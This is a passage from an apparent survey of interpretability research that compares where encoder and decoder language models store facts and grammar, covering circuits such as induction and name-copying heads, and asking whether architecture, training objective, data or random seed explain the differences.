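Changing these neurons made *this* about four times as likely and *these* less than half as likely, but it flipped BERT's preference between a right and a wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences. Suppressing the plural neuron also made *scattered* less likely, although that word is grammatical with singular nouns too. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together.

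They then tested whether a model edited with ROME also gets the implications of the edit right. After an edit that changes Anaxagoras's field to linguistics, the model should prefer *linguist* to *philosopher* after *Anaxagoras is a*. After an edit that changes Canada's capital to Rome, it should complete *Rome is the capital of* with *Canada*. The table gives the percentage of successes.

| Test | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
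|---|---|---|
| The edited statement, field of work | 99.8 | 100 |
| The matching occupation | 52.4 | 58.4 |
| The edited statement, *The capital of X is* | 99.8 | 100 |
| The same fact in reverse | 25.2 | 33.6 |

The occupation results are the more serious problem, because the edit fails almost half the time on a simple consequence about the same person. In another example, after an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for *tooth pain*. This could be because ROME ties the new answer to the vector for one subject phrase.

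The reversal test is harsher because the edit never touched the fact that Rome is the capital of Italy, so the new fact has to compete with a true one. Meng and colleagues had already said that GPT-2 XL stores the two directions separately and that changing both takes two edits. Masked models might do better, since they learn to fill gaps on either side. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* found the same kind of look-up in LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, when the answer was visible and the subject hidden.

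Part of the dispute is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues say that feed-forward layers contain "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, because knowledge should survive a change of wording. Even if they are right, the patterns behind *Dublin* could still lie mostly in those layers. More direct evidence about location comes from their repeat of the causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. The average across facts showed the two-step division between feed-forward layers at the subject and attention at the end, but with a second, weaker feed-forward effect near the end. Many individual facts did not show the division.

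A 2026 paper on current models, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, also argues that facts are not retrieved from a single location. Redundancy would help explain why edits succeed in so many layers. It would also mean that switching off one component understates its role, as with BERT's attention heads.

### Missing evidence for T5, RoBERTa and DeBERTa

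Among the five families, only BERT and GPT-2 have detailed studies of where facts are stored, and those studies used different methods. For T5, the closest results come from editing. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded more often in T5-XL (22.5% on one dataset and 47.9% on another) than in GPT-J (11.3% and 1.7%). Such scores can't show where T5 stores a fact, for the reasons Hase and colleagues give.

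The DecoderLens results on Flan-T5 do not show whether the encoder or the decoder retrieved the capitals. A tracing study could settle this by restoring hidden states in the encoder and the decoder in turn.

There seem to be no studies that locate facts in RoBERTa or DeBERTa. Dai and colleagues' method would work on RoBERTa with little change, but not on DeBERTa-v3's main network, which doesn't predict words.

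## Which components cause the output: circuits in GPT-2 and their counterparts in encoders

A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out one task in a model. A circuit analysis has to explain what each component does, which components pass information to which others, and whether together they account for the behaviour. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) defines a circuit as necessary and sufficient for the task, meaning that the model should fail when the circuit is switched off and still be able to succeed when everything else is.

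The results depend on how a head is switched off. Setting its output to zero is crude, because later layers may rely on the head's average output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the output with its average over similar texts. If the head normally passes on a name, the averaged output still indicates that there is a name, but not which one.

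### Activation patching on one sentence pair

Activation patching runs a model on two texts that differ in one respect and moves internal values from one run to the other. Take this pair:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to* (answer: *Mary*)
*When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to* (answer: *John*)

The measure is the score of *Mary* minus the score of *John*. Suppose it is 3 for the first text and −3 for the second. The researcher runs the second text again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with the value saved from the first text. If the difference rises to −1, the head has recovered

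(−1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 1/3

of the gap. Repeating this for every head and position shows which of them carry the information that separates the two texts. The causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL is a version of this method that uses noise instead of a second text.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising, used in the example above, puts a value from the clean run into the corrupted one. The opposite direction puts a value from the corrupted run into the clean one. The two can give different results when a model has redundant components. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, restoring one repairs the corrupted run, but corrupting one doesn't harm the clean run.

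Patching also traces only the effects of what differs between the texts. Both sentences above need a name next, so comparing them can't show how the model predicts a name rather than another kind of word.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains *The bank raised its rates* and later reaches *The bank* again. Two heads in different layers work together:

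1. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position. The position of *raised* now records that *bank* came before it.
2. The later head, the induction head, searches from the second *bank* for a position with this record. It attends to *raised* and increases the score of *raised* as the next word.

Induction heads work for any two tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen the pair in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for them with repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, and it must raise the score of the token it attends to.

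"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and this advantage grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 over the same period. (At 0.4 nats, the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.) One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in sequence, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

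The models' new errors also fit this explanation. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing *Dursleys* but worse at predicting *Potter* in the first *Mrs Potter*, because *Dursley* had followed *Mrs* until then.

The strongest evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning comes from interventions on small models. When Olsson and colleagues let each key include some of the previous token's key, one-layer models also acquired in-context learning. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlations, and they acknowledge that the models may instead have been learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

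*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed induction heads from larger decoders and tested the models on artificial token sequences. The Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

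*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found other heads that copy whole words or concepts rather than one token at a time. Without the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated exactly.

### The name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%, perhaps because it compares the right name with every other word in the vocabulary.

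Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. This replaces a head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along one route, such as the direct route to the output scores. Effects that pass through other heads then don't count. They found 26 heads, out of 144, in seven classes:

| Class | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | *went* | record that *John* came just before |
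| Duplicate-token heads | second *John* | attend to the first *John* and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | second *John* | attend to *went* and pass on the position of the first *John* |
| S-inhibition heads | final *to* | attend to the second *John* and steer the name movers away from *John* |
| Name movers | final *to* | attend to *Mary* and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | final *to* | lower the score of the name they attend to |
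| Backup name movers | final *to* | copy the name if the name movers are off |

The circuit finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The three name mover heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. In a test on names in general, the input name was among each head's five highest-scoring words over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

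The S-inhibition heads mostly transmit the position of the first *John* and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. The induction heads help supply this position, whereas in Olsson and colleagues' account they promote the word that followed the first *John*, which here would be *went*. So a head's function in one task doesn't determine its function in another.

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria, using the average score difference F.

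**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model. The circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller version with 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, comes even closer to the model's value, so this criterion can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the full model M to respond alike when any set of heads K is off:

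|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

If either of two heads can do a task alone, a circuit that includes only one of them is perfectly faithful. But with that head switched off, the circuit can no longer do the task, while the full model still can, using the other head. For GPT-2, the differences between the circuit and the full model were small when K, the set of heads switched off, was random or a whole class of heads. A search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score, so the circuit misses something important.

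**Minimality** requires every head to matter in some condition. Each does, although for some heads the effect is only about 1% of the original score.

The backup heads make completeness hard to achieve. Switching off all three name movers lowered the score by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

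If GPT-2 works by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should cause more errors, and it did. Adding a sentence such as *Mary had a good day* raised the share of cases in which GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding another mention of *John* instead lowered it to 0.4%.

### Objections to the circuit

Wang and colleagues analyzed only attention heads and left the role of the feed-forward layers open. GPT-2 can still do the task if it loses any single feed-forward layer after the first, but not if it loses all of them. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they found that some heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to the names, so the explanation may not apply even to the next larger model.

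Later work reproduces the locations of the main heads more reliably than the interpretation of what they do. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered the three name movers by activation patching in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. It calls head 7 in layer 10 a backup head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a negative name mover, a label that better fits its strongly negative effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that papers usually present only the final interpretation and rarely describe the cycle of proposing and testing behind it.

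The number of heads in a circuit depends on the model's training as well as the task. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compared ordinary GPT-2 with a version trained further to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the behaviour on a copying task took 61 heads in the ordinary model and nine in the sparser one.

Patching can create a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example by Makelov and colleagues, who patch a direction with two parts. One part varies with the concept but has no connection to the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The patch passes a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer through a route the unpatched model never uses.

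### What bidirectional attention changes

Patching only requires saving and overwriting internal values, so it works on both BERT and GPT-2. However, most of the tools and worked examples are for decoders. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes its graph of components for decoder-only transformers. A BERT circuit as detailed as the name-copying circuit is hard to find, and some steps of the analysis are harder on an encoder.

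The main difficulty is narrowing down the positions. The two sentences about Mary and John differ only at the tenth token, counting the comma. In GPT-2, the hidden states of the first nine tokens are therefore identical in both runs, so patching them can't change anything and only five positions are left to search. In BERT, the tenth token can affect every position from the first layer on, so all positions must be searched. GPT-2 also can't detect the repetition before the second *John*, while BERT could detect it at either *John*.

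A head's direct contribution to the output is also harder to measure in BERT, because BERT rescales the residual stream after every addition, so each later layer changes the size of earlier contributions. Ferrando and colleagues describe treating the scaling factor as a constant, which makes normalization a linear step plus a constant and allows the contributions to be separated again. This is an approximation, because the factor depends on the contributions.

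BERT also needs different prompts from GPT-2, with a mask for each missing token, and the number of masks reveals the length of the answer. A circuit analysis of DeBERTa-v3 would have to explain the scores for "original" and "replaced" instead of word predictions. In T5, cross-attention adds more paths to test.

Induction is an example of how a decoder's mechanism might work when attention runs in both directions. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studied six small masked diffusion models with two or three layers. Suppose such a model reads *The bank raised its rates* and later *The bank (mask) its rates*. Heads in the first layer record each position's left and right neighbours. An induction head in the next layer then attends from the mask to *raised*, the earlier word with matching neighbours, and copies it.

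A decoder's induction head attends to the token after an earlier match, while these heads attend to a token between two matches. They seem to use about five tokens of context, and matching two neighbours on each side instead of one nearly doubled their score. BERT is also trained to fill masks, so it could have such heads, but the models studied are much smaller than BERT and generate text over many steps. To find out, someone would have to test BERT directly on repeated random tokens with a mask.

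### Agreement neurons in masked and causal models

Encoders and decoders can be compared more directly on subject-verb agreement, because the same patching experiment works on both. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022) compared multilingual BERT with XGLM, a multilingual decoder, and also tested monolingual encoders.

For a text such as *The doctor near the cars (mask) it*, they divide the probability of the wrong verb form, *observe*, by that of the right one, *observes*. They then change one neuron to the value it has when the text begins with *The doctors*. If y is the ratio before the change and y′ the ratio after it, the neuron's effect is

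effect = y′ / y − 1

In an invented example, *observe* has a probability of 0.02 and *observes* 0.08, so y is 0.25. If patching one neuron changes these to 0.03 and 0.06, y′ is 0.5 and the effect is 1. A positive effect means the neuron carries information about the subject's grammatical number.

These "neurons" are apparently coordinates of the hidden states rather than units inside the feed-forward layers. Mueller and colleagues count 9,984 of them in BERT, with 768 for the embeddings and 768 for each of the 12 layers.

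The study compared the 30 strongest neurons for different sentence types and languages. Within English, each model uses some of the same neurons for different sentence types, such as *The athlete investigates* and sentences in which a phrase separates subject and verb. These neurons hardly overlap with those for common word pairs or plausible adjectives, so they aren't just outlier dimensions that affect every prediction.

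In XGLM, languages share significantly more agreement neurons than chance for all sentence types. In multilingual BERT, the overlap is significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other sentences that separate subject and verb. Even in XGLM, most agreement neurons are specific to one language.

The models also differ in how many neurons it takes to reach the largest effect, when the researchers patch the strongest neurons first. This table gives the percentages for sentences in which the verb directly follows the subject:

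| Language | Single-language encoder | Multilingual BERT | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8 | 8.7 | 16.5 |
| French | 10.6 | 29.8 | 24.0 |
| German | 8.7 | 6.7 | 18.0 |
| Dutch | 5.8 | 2.9 | 37.5 |

GPT-2 reaches its maximum at 25.0% in English. Agreement therefore tends to depend on fewer neurons in the masked models, except in French.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict the next word may lead to different representations of sentence structure than training it to fill in blanks. Their comparison can't establish this, because XGLM has twice as many layers as multilingual BERT and different training data. They also had to leave out XLM-R, another multilingual encoder, because its tokenizer splits too many of the nouns and verbs, so the multilingual result is based on only one model of each kind.

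In multilingual BERT, patching all the neurons often has almost no effect, but patching only the best subset changes the ratio several hundredfold. Mueller and colleagues conclude that many neurons weakly oppose the correct form, so tests of the model's output underestimate its sensitivity to grammar. Part of the large effect may come from the patch itself, because it mixes values from a singular and a plural sentence in a way no real text would produce.

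### Shared units for different kinds of agreement

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) looked at 67 areas of grammar in seven decoders, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, but in no encoders or T5 models. For each area, it selected the 1% of hidden-state coordinates whose size at the last token differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

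Subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement (*these horses*) and pronoun-antecedent agreement (*girls* and *themselves*) share many of these coordinates. Each kind's coordinates overlap by 15 to 23% with those for the other kinds, compared with 6 to 8% for other areas of grammar. Across 57 languages, the coordinates for subject-verb agreement overlap more between languages with similar syntax, which is consistent with the shared neurons in XGLM.

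Switching off the selected coordinates lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, while switching off random ones lowered it by 1.7. The effect ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma, and was 4.1 in GPT-2 XL. The evidence that models use these coordinates is therefore much stronger for some decoders than for others.

The same test on BERT might need a different choice of token, since the relevant difference could be at the verb or the separator.

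*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) found that grammar also depends on a small group of feed-forward neurons in Llama, Mistral and Qwen decoders. Zeroing negative inputs to the activation function in 1% of each layer's neurons sharply lowered grammatical accuracy. In Llama, errors on other benchmarks rose by only about 4 points. Changing 40% of the neurons, chosen to raise perplexity by the same amount, left grammar largely intact but raised the other errors by about 11 points. The experiment should also be possible in BERT, because its activation function lets negative inputs through.

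### Syntactic attention during BERT's training

All these experiments intervene on trained models, which might fail without a component only because the rest of the network has adapted to it. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) therefore changed BERT's attention during training to test whether the model needs syntactic attention heads to learn grammar.

They first trained BERT-base normally and tracked how well its attention heads linked words in a dependency relation, using Clark and colleagues' method. This attention pattern appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Scores on BLiMP, the test of grammatical preferences, began rising sharply soon after. As with induction heads, a specialized attention pattern and a new ability emerged close together.

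Between these two events, the intrinsic dimension of BERT's hidden states rose abruptly, although it fell during most of training. Razzhigaev and colleagues found a simpler pattern in decoders, where the dimension rose and later declined.

To intervene, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

loss = masked-word loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of words in a dependency relation, and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three training runs were:

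| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | GLUE, language understanding | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalizing syntactic attention throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Rewarding it made the model worse at predicting words and no better at grammar. A brief early penalty helped slightly, although the advantage was no longer significant with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the brief penalty gave BERT time to learn another strategy that syntactic attention would otherwise crowd out. Models did worst when the penalty ended while they were acquiring that strategy, at around 6,000 steps.

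Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention necessary for grammatical abilities, but a BLiMP score of 0.67 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some grammar. The penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because words in a dependency relation are often neighbours. Penalizing attention to equally close but unrelated words would show how much of the damage is specific to syntax. Normal runs with more syntactic attention did not have better grammar, so the amount of syntactic attention can't be used to rank finished models.

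### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and single coordinates may be the wrong units for a circuit, because one coordinate can take part in representing many things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find better units, called features. They turn a hidden state h into a long list of feature strengths z, and then rebuild h from them:

h ≈ b + Dz

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction with few active features. A typical setting has 64 times as many features as coordinates, with 32 features active per token. For BERT-base, this would be 49,152 features.

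Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing. One method they cover, LangSAE, applies a sparse autoencoder to multilingual-e5, an encoder that represents each text as a single vector for search. LangSAE removes features associated with the text's language from that vector, so that a query can match documents in other languages more easily. Sparse autoencoders can therefore be useful on an encoder, but LangSAE doesn't explain how the encoder computes the vector. Sparse autoencoders for the token vectors of BERT or ModernBERT are hard to find.

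Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder should treat the usual interpretability scores with caution. One language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and the score measures how well a model can use that description to judge whether marked tokens activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Pythia decoders with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that features from models with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, so the method does detect some regularity.

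Much of that regularity probably comes from token identity. In the random models, features at every layer mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range. A feature that is active only for *bank* is easy to describe and gets a high score, even if the model has learned nothing about what the word means.

This problem could be especially serious for BERT, because most input tokens can still be identified from its last-layer hidden states. A convincing study would compare the features of a trained BERT with those of a BERT with random weights, then switch features off to see whether the predictions change.

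## Whether architecture, objective or data explains the differences

Papers that compare model families often attribute what they find to architecture. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. BERT and GPT-2 differ in some internal measure.
2. BERT is an encoder and GPT-2 is a decoder.
3. So the difference in architecture explains the difference in the measure.

The conclusion follows only if no other difference between the two models affects the measure. The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because researchers have usually measured only one published checkpoint from each family.

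A difference in anisotropy between a decoder and an encoder may not come from architecture. In Timkey and van Schijndel's data, the last-layer representations of random words are far more similar in GPT-2, a decoder, than in BERT, an encoder. But they are also more similar in RoBERTa than in BERT, by nearly three quarters as much, even though both are encoders of the same design.

### What else differs between two families

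| | BERT-base | GPT-2, smallest | RoBERTa-base | DeBERTa-v3-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | both directions | earlier tokens only | both directions | both directions |
| Objective | masked words, next sentence | next token | masked words | replaced tokens |
| Position | absolute | absolute | absolute | relative |
| Normalization | after each addition | before each step | after each addition | after each addition |
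| Training text | 16 GB, books and Wikipedia | 40 GB, web pages | 160 GB, mixed | 160 GB, mixed |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 128,000 |

BERT and GPT-2 differ in every row except position encoding. RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 seem better matched, since both are encoders trained on the same amount of text, but they differ in objective, position encoding and vocabulary. DeBERTa-v3's steep loss of word identity in its last layers could come from any of these three differences.

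All four models have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, but they differ in total size and amount of training. DeBERTa-v3's vocabulary takes about 98 million parameters, compared with 39 million for RoBERTa's. RoBERTa processed about sixteen times as many sequences as BERT, and most of BERT's were only a quarter as long. Each column describes a single training run with one random seed.

### How much one recipe varies by chance

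Two runs of the same training code produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the training text are random. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) measured this variation by training BERT-base 25 times. The paper distinguishes an artifact, one particular set of weights, from the procedure that produced it.

One test used a small network, trained on BERT's frozen hidden states, to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The correlation between the network's gender preferences for 60 occupations and US employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 BERT models, although accuracy hardly varied (62.6%, give or take 1.2 points). Chance in training the small network contributes to this spread but would explain less than half of it.

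Two of the seeds had average correlations of 0.37 and 0.57, a significant difference (p = 0.009). If these had been BERT and RoBERTa, a researcher might well have attributed the difference to RoBERTa's larger training set. The p-value is somewhat too low because one of these seeds had already stood out from the others.

Chance affects results most on text unlike the training data. After fine-tuning on MNLI, models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90% of ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on the hardest half of HANS, a set of sentence pairs with misleading word overlap, varied by nearly 20 points.

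The original BERT checkpoint, on which most research on this family relies, is unusual even among models trained with a similar recipe. It recognized duplicate questions better than all 25 new models that Sellam and colleagues trained, but scored 1.9 to 2.9 points lower than those models on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test. Different training settings may explain part of this, because the new models were trained for twice as many steps and with long sequences throughout.

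The Multi-Bootstrap is a statistical test for comparing procedures. It draws random samples of seeds and test examples, both with replacement, computes the difference between the two procedures, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the difference is. In a comparison of two ways to reduce gender bias, the test gave a p-value of 0.132. Resampling only the seeds gave 0.005, and resampling only the examples gave 0.053, so ignoring either source of chance would have made the result look stronger than it was.

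Testing one BERT and one GPT-2 on more sentences doesn't solve this problem, because there is still only one model of each kind. Sellam and colleagues mention that Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the Mistral-7B model) released ten GPT-2 models. Comparing these with the 25 BERTs would be a better test.

*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed five of the retrained BERTs for nine properties, including part of speech, coreference and sentiment, at many points during training. The layer depth at which each property was easiest to decode varied little between seeds, but the directions that the probes used were almost unrelated, with angles above 80° between seeds, where 90° means no overlap.

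The large angles don't show that the models represent language differently. If you shuffled BERT's 768 coordinates and rearranged its weights to match, the function it computes wouldn't change, but a probe would find the same information in different directions. Random starting weights amount to an arbitrary shuffle of this kind. So a finding about coordinate 308 or a particular agreement neuron applies to only one checkpoint, even though findings about layers can apply to a whole model family.

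The layers that encode information for a task depend on how long the model has trained. In *Subspace Chronicles*, the probes gained most of their accuracy on syntax within the first 10,000 of two million steps, but the tasks did not separate into different layers until about 500,000 steps. By then, topic classification had moved to lower layers and sentiment to higher ones. A difference in layer order between two model families could therefore mean that one trained for longer.

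### One architecture, five objectives

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, held the architecture and data fixed. They trained BERT-base on books and Wikipedia with five objectives:

- *Masked words*: predict the missing word, as in BERT.
- *Manipulated words*: detect tokens that someone has shuffled or replaced at random, a simpler relative of replaced-token detection.
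- *First character*: predict only the first character of the missing word.
- *Character codes*: add up the numerical codes of the missing word's characters and predict the remainder after dividing by five. For *raised* the sum is 632 and the answer is 2, while for *lowered* it is 754 and the answer is 4.
- *Random labels*: predict a number from 0 to 4 that has no connection with the word.

They then trained probes on the classification token at every layer and reported the best layer for each of nine sentence-level tasks. The table shows five of the tasks, the average of all nine, and the score after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests.

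| Objective | Tree depth | Top-level phrases | Swapped neighbours | Subject number | Replaced word | Average of nine | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 41.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| Manipulated words | 45.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 59.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| First character | 43.4 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Character codes | 43.3 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
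| Random labels | 39.6 | 71.4 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 67.3 | 56.4 |
| No training | 29.8 | 55.2 | 50.1 | 67.4 | 50.6 | 58.2 | not given |

Alajrami and Aletras expected the last three objectives to teach BERT much less about language, because people can't guess the answers. But the average scores for predicting first characters and character codes are almost the same as for predicting masked words, so Alajrami and Aletras suggest that data and model size matter more than the objective.

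This conclusion is too broad. A model can only predict the character codes of a missing word by working out which words are likely to fill the gap, so this objective is still a form of word prediction with less specific targets. Only the random-label objective gives the model nothing to learn about words, and the model trained on it is nine points behind on the probes and over 23 behind on GLUE.

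The scores are also weaker evidence about pretraining than they seem. Among smaller models with four layers, the one trained on random labels did slightly better on subject number (83.8) than the one trained on masked words (83.5), even though random labels can't have taught it grammatical number. The probes were neural networks, each trained on 100,000 sentences, so they may have learned much of the task themselves, and there was no control task to check this.

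The objective has its clearest effects on single tasks. Training a model to spot manipulated words helps most with phrases and swapped neighbouring words, which fits ELECTRA's strong results on syntax. A model trained to spot shuffled tokens would naturally be good at spotting two swapped words. But Alajrami and Aletras seem to have pretrained each model only once, so differences of a few points may be due to the random seed.

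All five models also had bidirectional attention, so the study has no bearing on the difference between BERT's objective and GPT-2's.

### Switching an encoder to causal training and back

A more direct test is to take one encoder and temporarily train it the way GPT is trained. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) applies this test to ModernBERT and its French counterpart, ModernCamemBERT. One copy of the French model was trained on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text with next-token prediction and a causal mask, then returned to masked-word prediction and two-way attention for another billion tokens. A second copy was trained on the same text with masked-word prediction throughout. Both copies had the same architecture and final objective, so only their training history differed.

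To compare them, Touchent and de la Clergerie used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, it builds a table of the dot products between the vectors of every pair of texts, K for one model and L for the other, and measures how well the tables match:

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²))

CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the texts in the same way and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. It avoids the problem with comparing directions because shuffling the coordinates doesn't change any dot product.

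The two copies diverged by 56.5% on average, measured as 1 − CKA. In a control, two copies that both trained on masked words, with different random seeds, diverged by 49.7%, so much of the 56.5% may be ordinary variation between runs rather than an effect of causal training.

The results are clearer layer by layer. In the first eight of the 22 layers, the causal phase changed the model 5 to 44 times as much as a new seed did, while in the middle and upper layers the two had about the same effect. The ratios can overstate the difference when the seed has very little effect, but the raw curves also show large changes in the lower layers only after causal training.

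Touchent and de la Clergerie then froze some layers during the causal phase and measured the average F1 score on eight French biomedical tasks:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked words only | 58.9 |
| Causal phase, then masked words | 61.6 |
| Same, with layers 0 to 7 frozen in the causal phase | 59.3 |
| Same, with layers 8 to 14 frozen in the causal phase | 61.2 |

The benefit of the causal phase nearly disappears when the lower layers are frozen, which is good evidence that those layers matter. But no run froze them while training only on masked words, so we can't tell whether freezing them would hurt any training on new text. The freezing experiments also cover just one French model, and the causal phase helped less in English (0.3 to 0.8 points).

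The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective because three things changed at once. The model predicted the next token instead of a masked one, lost access to later tokens, and learned from every position instead of 30% of them. Touchent and de la Clergerie favour the last change as the explanation.

Voita and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that the objective affected the top layers, where the masked model recovered the identity of each word. This does not conflict with the ModernBERT result, because both copies of ModernBERT finished training by predicting masked words and would have adapted their top layers to that task.

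### Matched encoders and decoders

The Ettin models are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of BERT-style and GPT-style models at a realistic scale. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters on up to two trillion tokens. (The paper refers to five pairs but lists six sizes.) The encoder and decoder in each pair have the same data, number of layers, width and training schedule, and differ only in attention and objective.

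Weller and colleagues measured what the models can do:

- On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2, ahead of the decoder with 400 million (88.2).
- Encoders were also better at retrieving relevant passages for a search query.
- Decoders were better on average at generative tasks, and their lead over encoders that had switched to causal training grew with size. Encoders still won on some of these tasks that resemble classification, such as ARC, a set of school science questions (35.6 against 33.6 at 400 million parameters).
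- When predicting a missing pronoun, encoders chose gender-neutral ones more often, while both types favoured male over female ones.

They also continued training each model on the opposite objective for 50 billion tokens, but this didn't close the gap. At 400 million parameters, a decoder switched to masked training scored 41.4 on retrieval, compared with 42.2 for the model trained as an encoder from the start.

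The differences between BERT's and GPT-2's data or tokenizers therefore don't fully explain the difference in behaviour between encoders and decoders. The pronoun result is less certain because gender bias varied so much between seeds of the same BERT, although the result is based on several model sizes.

None of these measurements covers the models' internals, and internal analyses of the Ettin pairs are hard to find. The pairs would suit such analyses well because the weights are public, each model has 236 checkpoints, and the models in the 150-million-parameter pair have 22 layers and a width of 768. Running Clark and colleagues' attention tests or Timkey and van Schijndel's cosine measurements on one pair would remove most of the confounds listed in the table.

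Ettin can't separate the effect of the attention pattern from that of the training objective, though. Next-token prediction doesn't work for an encoder, but a decoder can train on masked words, predicting each one from only the words to its left. None of these studies includes such a decoder, which could be compared with an ordinary decoder to test the objective and with an encoder to test the attention pattern.

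### Comparisons across many unmatched models

Another approach is to test many models and look for patterns. If most encoders differ from most decoders, one unusual dataset or seed can't be the reason. This approach can't separate the effects of properties that always occur together, such as two-way attention and masked training.

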